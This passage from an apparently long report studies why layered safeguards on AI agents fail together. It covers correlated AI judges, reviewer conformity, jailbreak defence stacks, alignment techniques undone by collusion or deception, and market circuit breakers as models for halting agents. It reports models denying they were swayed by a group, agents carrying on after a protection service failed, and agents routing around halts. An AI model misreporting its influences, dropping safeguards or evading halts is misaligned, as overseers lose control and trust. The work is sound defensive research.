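If the two models actually agree in this sense on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gave to each option. Among 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 (1 is perfect). The higher scores were partly deserved, since the more similar models were often more accurate. After the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They didn't show that similarity causes the bias, because nobody knows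 how to make a model less similar without also changing its ability.

Two studies suggest that large panels of AI judges provide much less independent judgment than their size implies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones, and adding judges beyond five made almost no difference. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones.

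A standard statistical formula explains why the benefit runs out. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, then

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

With r = 0.2, ten judges are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones, a hundred are equivalent to 4.8, and no number is equivalent to more than five. If ten AI reviewers all approve a payment, the firm should therefore be much less reassured than if the reviewers were independent.

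### False consensus among reviewers

Reviewers can also fail together if they see one another's verdicts. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked small open models questions they had already answered correctly, this time after several invented participants had all given the same wrong answer. Every model sometimes switched to the wrong answer, especially when it had been unsure of its own. In a test of one model, the invented participants did little harm when they gave a mixture of wrong answers, so the effect seems to have depended mainly on their agreeing with one another.

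*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested 11 models on 3,299 reasoning questions, with six invented agents answering first. When the six agreed on a wrong answer, the five main models abandoned an average of 23.5% of the answers they had got right alone. The figure rose to 31.3% when the six had answered correctly in earlier rounds.

A third figure, 47.2%, comes from a test in which the six agents had been wrong earlier but were now right. The models often abandoned a correct answer when these agents also chose it. Weng and colleagues count this as conformity, but it looks more like distrust. A monitor with this tendency could reject a true warning because the agent that sent it had been wrong before.

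Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of bad payments when working alone, but now review them in turn and see the earlier verdicts. If a reviewer who would have caught a bad payment goes along with an earlier approval 23.5% of the time, that reviewer's miss rate after an approval is

10% + 90% × 23.5% ≈ 31%.

The chance that all three miss is then 0.10 × 0.31 × 0.31, or about 1%, ten times the rate for independent reviewers. The calculation is only an illustration, because Weng and colleagues' figure comes from groups of six and from models that companies have since replaced.

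Newer models conform too, at least when the group's answer is plausible. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model chose a word to complete a sentence, 100 times alone and 100 times after reading other participants' choices. When ten participants chose a word that the model sometimes chose alone, the model chose it more often, by 49 percentage points on average. When the participants chose a word with a very different meaning, the shift was zero. Five participants had nearly as much effect as ten.

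Many of these sentences have more than one good answer, so following the group may do no harm, and the experiment doesn't show that the newest models abandon answers they know to be right. But fraudsters try to make false invoices look plausible, so a reviewer that follows the group on close calls may do so when an independent check matters most.

Telling models to resist the group has had mixed results. When Weng and colleagues asked models to double-check their answers, the rate at which Llama3-70B adopted trusted agents' wrong answers fell from 44% to 23%, but the rate for Qwen2-72B rose from 31% to 45%. Asking a model whether others influenced it is also unreliable, because Qwen2-72B denied it in 253 of 260 cases where it had changed its answer to match the group or had been misled.

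Zhu and colleagues had more success with a devil's advocate, an extra participant who disagreed with the majority. This reduced conformity even when the dissenter was also wrong, mostly in the models that conformed most. Hiding the verdicts until every reviewer has decided is simpler and prevents reviewers from copying one another, though they may still all accept the same forged invoice.

### Joint failures in stacks of defences

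*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions, first separately and then all together. Wherever the measurements were precise enough to compare, more attacks got through the combined defences than the separate results had predicted. The combined defences also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60%. Four of the seven defences left the model's response to almost every attack unchanged, so there was much less protection than the number of layers suggested.

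The defences tended to fail together, but the researchers could not attribute this to similarities in how the defences worked. Much of the overlap seems to have arisen because some kinds of harmful response were easier to elicit than others. Among pairs of defences that did not include a guard model, 71% of the association disappeared when the researchers controlled for how easily the undefended model produced each kind of harmful response.

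Difficulty alone can make safeguards fail together. Suppose half of all bad payments are obvious, and each of three safeguards misses 1% of them. The other half are subtle, and each safeguard misses 19%. Each then misses 10% overall. Even if the safeguards err independently within each half, the share that gets past all three is

(0.01³ + 0.19³) / 2 ≈ 0.34%,

over three times the 0.1% that their average miss rates suggest. They need not share any specific flaw.

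Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether the training methods meant to make models safe would fail together. They compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in ability, collusion between AI systems, or a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. They relied on the literature and their own reasoning, and ran no experiments.

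Three of the techniques were vulnerable to the same five conditions. These techniques are training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. All three add to the usual way of training language models and mostly assume that judging an answer is easier than producing it. If that assumption is wrong, a developer that uses all three could see them fail at the same time.

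Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, which could expose a deceptive model but fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, so collusion is not a problem, but a deceptive model might evade it. Both techniques depend on safe behaviour carrying over from training to new situations. Scientist AI, the approach behind Lu and Bengio's proposed Predictor, is the only technique that avoids this dependence, but Dung and Mai expect it to be less capable, which gives companies a reason not to use it.

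Their comparison helps identify combinations worth testing, but it can't give a joint miss rate, because two techniques may be vulnerable to the same condition and still fail on different occasions.

### Making safeguards different

Checking an agent with a different model helps, but the benefit is limited. In one experiment in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. Changing vendors may not help much by itself. In Kim and colleagues' two sets of questions, having the same developer raised models' agreement on errors by only 2 and 7 percentage points after adjustment for other factors, so most of the agreement was also present between models from different companies.

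An older remedy is N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program independently and the system uses the majority result. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later criticised the Swiss cheese model, tested this method in the 1980s. According to *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the programs often failed on the same inputs because the teams interpreted ambiguous instructions alike and chose similar designs.

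*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents, using different agent systems, models and programming languages. On a million test inputs, a single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three that voted failed 131 times, about two-thirds fewer. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have left less than one failure. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, so clearer instructions might prevent failures that adding more programmers would not.

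This is the best of these tests of whether diversity lowers joint failure, but it concerns programs whose answers can be checked. It doesn't measure how far an error spreads when agents pass it on.

Fixed rules differ from models more fundamentally. For example, the hold on payments to new accounts applies regardless of how the supplier's message is worded. But a rule and a model can still fail together if both rely on the altered supplier record. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) examines whether safeguards on agents' actions fail together by testing hand-written rules alongside AI judges. Failures were correlated within its pairs of judges, consistent with an earlier finding.

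Permissions enforced outside the model also keep working when the model is wrong. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recommends combining a safety-trained model with controls such as restricted memory access, isolated tools and human review of irreversible actions, but does not test them together. It also found no defence for seven of the 28 combinations of system layer and attack timing it considered.

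An outside control must also block the action when the control itself breaks down. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) tested whether agents carried on without a protection service when researchers made it fail. Without added defences, the rate of lost protection reached 75% for one model and 47% for another. With either of two defences in place, there were no such losses in 576 scheduled runs. Agents without these defences often finished their tasks, so a firm that checked only for completed work might not notice that a safeguard had stopped working.

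### What diversity costs

Adding different models to a majority vote can reduce accuracy if some of them are worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, so the vote made about 65% more errors. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

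At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote can't use a correct answer that most models reject. A firm could instead let any one reviewer block a payment. It would then catch every bad payment that any reviewer catches, but it would also get every reviewer's false alarms. If 15 reviewers each wrongly block 2% of good payments, and do so independently, together they block

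1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 26%.

Using fewer reviewers for routine payments would limit this cost. Xing and Lin propose adaptive redundancy, in which a system runs more checks when the risk is higher. The firm would then have to classify the risk correctly, since a fraudulent payment that looks routine would get the fewest checks.

Accuracy can matter more than diversity. In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues found that employers hired better candidates when they used the latest model from each of several companies than when they chose models at random, even though the latest models' errors were more alike. A weak monitor that differs from the existing safeguards is therefore worth using only if it catches something they miss.

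### When another layer is worth adding

Adding a second safeguard can help even when the two tend to fail together. In the opening calculation, it cut the number of missed actions from 1,000 to 526, although both safeguards shared a weakness. A firm with only one check on large payments should probably add another, even if the two are not fully independent.

Adding more safeguards then helps much less. The third stops only about 25 more bad actions and the fourth about one, because almost all the remaining ones exploit the shared weakness. Even a fourth safeguard that caught 95% of all bad actions would still let 500 through if it had the same weakness.

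By contrast, suppose the wholesaler phones the supplier on an old number before paying, but reaches someone who can confirm the account only half the time and pays anyway the other half. The call would catch only 50% of bad payments, but because it doesn't depend on the altered record, it would cut the number missed from 501 to about 251.

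## Circuit breakers in financial markets

Stock and futures markets are an older example of systems in which errors can spread from one program to another, since trading programs react to one another's orders in fractions of a second. Regulators have tried several safeguards against these cascades and recorded the results in detail. The main one is the circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a set limit. Most trading programs follow narrow instructions and do not plan as AI agents do, so markets offer evidence about stopping the spread of a fault but very little about misaligned goals.

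### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down over 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint staff report by the regulators of shares (the SEC) and futures (the CFTC), traces the fall to one large sale and the trading programs that reacted to it.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, so its price tracks the whole market. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

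High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume of trading, so the program sold faster. For example, if 100,000 contracts trade in one minute, such a program sells 9,000 in the next. If resales raise trading to 200,000, it sells 18,000, even though no new investor wants to buy. In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

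The fall spread from futures to shares because many firms trade both. Their programs also stopped trading when prices moved past internal limits, and when many stopped together, few buyers remained. About 14% of securities fell more than 10% below their 2:40 p.m. price, and some traded at one cent.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange where the E-mini trades, paused the contract for five seconds. CME's executive chairman told the Senate that the contract reopened at 1056.75 and rose nearly 4%, to 1097, within three minutes (Duffy, 2010). CME Group (2010) said share prices recovered because the pause gave people time to enter, change or cancel orders.

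CME designed the safeguard and has an interest in its success, but the timing partly supports the claim. The recovery began before the fund group's program stopped selling at about 2:51, so the end of the sale did not cause it. According to the SEC, selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the five-second pause. However, prices had fallen so far that buyers might have returned within seconds even without the pause.

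The pause did not stop the cascade everywhere, as some shares and funds kept falling while the E-mini recovered. A separate circuit breaker for the whole share market was not triggered, because the Dow Jones index fell about 9% and the lowest limit was 10%. That limit also did not apply after 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the large sale began. Much of the repair came after the market closed, when the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level.

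Members of a committee advising the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but warned that it might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Buyers in 2010 needed only a moment to see that prices had fallen too far, but after a real disaster they might need hours to decide what companies were worth.

### August 2015, when halts hid prices

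After the flash crash, regulators introduced automatic trading pauses for individual securities whose prices moved too far from their recent average. Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), of the fund company BlackRock, call 24 August 2015 the first real opportunity to judge these reforms. Markets opened sharply lower that Monday, and InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* counts 1,278 halts. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds whose shares trade on an exchange.

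A fund of this kind holds a basket of other shares. If the fund becomes cheaper than its basket, trading firms can buy the fund and sell the basket, which brings the prices back together. But they need to know what the basket is worth, and on 24 August they often didn't. Five minutes after the market opened, the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015).

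Traders quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* said that halts in individual shares kept them from pricing the funds properly. They protected themselves by offering sellers less and asking buyers for more. Repeated halts in the funds then delayed the price correction. Novick and colleagues count 773 halts after rises and 505 after falls, so about 60% interrupted rising prices. Many of these funds were probably recovering from prices that had been too low.

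The halts were only part of the cause. The price of a fund tracking Nasdaq shares also swung wildly, even though every Nasdaq share opened on time. 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts. But for the funds that had several halts, a safeguard on one security removed information traders needed to price another.

A similar problem kept the market-wide circuit breaker from triggering, even though its threshold had by then been lowered to a 7% fall. The largest S&P 500 fund fell 7.8%, and the shares it held fell 8%. The official index fell only 5.2%, probably because it used Friday's closing prices for shares that hadn't yet opened on the New York exchange. A circuit breaker can fail even when its halting mechanism works if the data it uses is out of date.

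### China's four days and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016 and suspended it a week later. A move of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% ended trading for the day. Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that on 4 January the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m. and 7% at 1:33 p.m., less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached the two limits at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., so the market closed for the day after about 13 minutes of trading.

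Many observers blamed the magnet effect, in which a limit draws prices towards it. Suppose an investor has to sell 10,000 shares today and would normally sell them in ten lots. If the index is down 6.5%, the investor may fear that the market will close before the last lot is sold, and so sell all the shares at once. When many investors do this, their sales push the decline to 7% and the market closes.

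Jian and colleagues looked for this effect in second-by-second prices of index futures. As the index approached a limit, sudden price jumps became more likely, but neither the chance of a further fall nor ordinary volatility increased. Demand for immediate trades rose, while the supply of standing offers did not. In a comparison period without the circuit breaker, the index moved far enough to have triggered it, yet its distance from the limit did not predict jumps. This comparison makes the result more convincing, but the result rests on only four days with the rule in force, after a summer in which the index had fallen 45%.

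Other research supports the effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model in which investors anticipate a halt, and volatility and trading rise as the market nears the limit. Their market data were consistent with the model. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that the pull of individual shares' price ceilings grew sixfold as the market index came within 3% of its own limit, though the evidence came from only a small group of shares. According to *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, the Chinese halts also delayed the process by which trading reveals what shares are worth.

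Other studies support the opposite result. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that price limits on individual shares calmed trading. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), the exchanges' trade association, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the American halts of March 2020.

The disagreement may arise because traders risk different losses under different rules. A trader who can sell again in 15 minutes has much less reason to hurry than one who may have to wait until the next day. China's threshold for closing the market for the day was only two percentage points beyond its threshold for a 15-minute halt, so traders had good reason to rush when trading resumed.

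On 27 October 1997, a 350-point fall in the Dow Jones index halted trading on American exchanges for half an hour. Trading resumed at 3:06 p.m., and 24 minutes later the fall reached the next limit, 550 points, which closed the market for the day. Reviewers concluded that the limits were too low, and that the small gap between them and the threat of closure might have added to the selling.

The limits were set in points, so they had also become more sensitive as share prices rose. In 1988 a fall of 250 points was 12% of the index, but by October 1997 a fall of 350 points was only 4.5%. The exchanges switched to percentages in 1998. A firm that halts its agents once they send a combined 1,000 messages in an hour could make the same mistake, because each agent it adds brings ordinary traffic closer to the limit.

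Another remedy is to halt trading when volatility, rather than price, reaches a limit. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes this rule, which weakens the magnet effect in the paper's mathematical model.

### The American halts of March 2020

The revised American rule had a much larger test in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. The S&P 500 fell 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges with advice from trading and investment firms, found that the mechanism had worked as intended. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading promptly, and every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

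The halts required a lot of coordination. Software compared the index with its limits every second and sent halt messages to the exchanges, and staff opened a conference call before the index had fallen 7%. CME halted its futures manually after hearing the announcement on the call, so its halts began about a minute late, and about 4,400 contracts traded during those delays. The options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 late trades, but CME cancelled none.

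The Working Group also concluded that the halts seemed to calm the market without causing harm. Prices became steadier after trading resumed, but extreme swings often subside anyway, and there was no similar day without a halt for comparison. After the halts, the index still fell to daily lows of 8.0%, 9.6%, 12.2% and 9.8% below the previous close.

On the magnet effect, the Working Group argued that prices had settled at levels that had little to do with the limits at 7% and 13%. That is some evidence against a pull towards 13%, but weaker evidence against a pull towards 7%, because an index can fall quickly towards a limit and then fall further for other reasons. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices appeared to fall faster as they neared 7%, although on three of the four days they then steadied around that level.

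The sudden fall in 2010 was largely a product of trading itself, while the falls in March 2020 were a response to real bad news about the pandemic. Hui Chen, who co-wrote *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, asked in an MIT Sloan article whether so many pauses were necessary during "a major fundamental shock". A halt can give people time to find a mistake, but it can't fix the underlying problem when prices fall because of a pandemic.

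*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated programs trading with one another after a burst of erroneous orders. Circuit breakers and price limits slowed the fall in prices about equally well when they had the same settings. According to the study, any advantage of circuit breakers applies only to erroneous orders and to rules on single shares, because a limit on the whole index can prompt a rush to sell.

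### Perrow and the high-reliability reply

The events of August 2015 fit Charles Perrow's argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that complex, tightly coupled systems will eventually have serious accidents, however careful their operators are. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little time to intervene. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they happen often.

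Each safeguard added to a system is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow discussed the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant in 1966 and some of the fuel melted. The piece came from a safety feature that the designers had added late. Safeguards can also encourage people to take more risks, as when ships with radar travel faster in fog.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied by studying organisations that ran dangerous, complex systems with few serious accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described flight operations on American aircraft carriers. Crews trained constantly, and several people watched each landing. Even the most junior sailor on deck could stop operations without asking a superior. On this view, overlapping safeguards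 can work if people keep practising with them and looking for their weaknesses.

Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). These weapons had never exploded by accident, which seemed to support the Berkeley researchers' theory. But Sagan found many near misses, including some in which the safety measures themselves caused trouble, so part of the good record may have been luck. This makes Perrow's theory difficult to refute, because its supporters can always attribute a long safe period to luck.

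The market record gives each theory some support. In August 2015, halts interacted in ways that traders could not manage in time. By March 2020, exchanges were testing their halts four times a year, and shares reopened fastest after the fourth halt that month. The Working Group thought practice from the earlier halts might have helped, but the fourth halt also followed a more gradual fall and came when all the shares were already trading.

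The Berkeley reply is harder to apply to AI agents because it depends on people understanding what is happening and having time to act. A sailor can see an obstacle on the deck, but OpenAI's staff did not understand what the agents' message board made possible, even though they had an alarm and the power to stop the test on 27 June. A firm could rehearse such alarms with its staff, much as exchanges rehearse halts.

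### Circuit breakers for AI agents

Recent proposals would adapt market safeguards to agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes a controlled marketplace where software monitors for sudden increases in transactions between agents, unusual concentrations of resources, or rapid creation of new tools. The marketplace would first raise transaction costs or slow access for particular agents, and could then pause all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume only after a person or system had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

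Reid and colleagues suggest similar circuit breakers for marketplaces, along with a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and its effect. A constant delay might avoid the magnet effect, because agents would have no limit to reach before everyone else. But it would also slow every honest transaction.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) uses a map of which agents depend on which. In its worked example, one of 17 agents fails, and the software blocks the six that depend on it directly or indirectly while the other ten continue. This is much less disruptive than halting all of them, but the example doesn't show how often the method would contain a real fault. The map must also be complete, but in July OpenAI's agents built connections that their developers had not intended.

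Halting an agent effectively may also be hard. *The Law of Stop* (2026) identifies six places to stop an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running its program, the servers running the model, the computing hardware, and the power supply. A halt at only one of these places may not stop the whole system. For example, if someone cuts off one tool, the program may try again or complete the task with another.

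The market episodes suggest five conditions that make a circuit breaker more likely to work.

| Condition | US share market | Agents inside one firm | Agents on the open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A current measure of the trouble | A share index, if its prices are up to date | Often possible for orders, payments and traffic | No common measure |
| Authority to halt everyone | Exchanges follow a common rule | The firm has it | Nobody has it |
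| No easy way around the halt | Share and options exchanges stop together | Achievable if the firm controls every tool and connection | Agents can move to another service |
| Useful work during the pause | Buyers assess prices and place orders | Staff or software can check the facts | Each organisation investigates separately |
| Power to undo the damage | Exchanges can cancel some trades | The firm can restore its own records | It needs other parties' help |

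At the drinks wholesaler, a circuit breaker could halt all ordering if the ten warehouses together requested twice their usual number of bottles. It would catch a misreading shared by all ten, even if each order looked normal on its own. It would probably miss a single warehouse's mistake, because one extra order for 440 bottles would barely change the total. Circuit breakers are best at detecting faults that change a rate or a sum, and they may miss a false statement that spreads through ordinary-looking messages.

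Someone at the firm must also use the pause to check the stock figure, either by comparing it with last week's count or by telephoning the warehouse. A pause in a market lets new buyers arrive, but if the wholesaler merely stops its agents for 15 minutes, the false figure will still be there when they restart, and a claim that was above the growth threshold before the halt will continue to spread.

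Agents might also rush to beat a limit. Suppose the ordering agents know that all purchases stop once the day's total reaches $100,000. At $90,000, an agent told to prevent empty shelves has a reason to place tomorrow's order immediately. Hiding the running total from the agents might help, although agents that share information could estimate it. The prediction that agents would rush is based on the behaviour of human traders, and a firm could test it in a simulation before relying on the limit.

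On the open internet, each organisation can still halt its own agents. A shop could limit its losses from the false lemonade warning by stopping its agent from cancelling more than a few orders an hour. But separate limits can cause trouble when many organisations reach them at the same time. In the flash crash, each trading firm had a sensible reason to stop its programs when prices moved too far, but together they left the market with almost no buyers.
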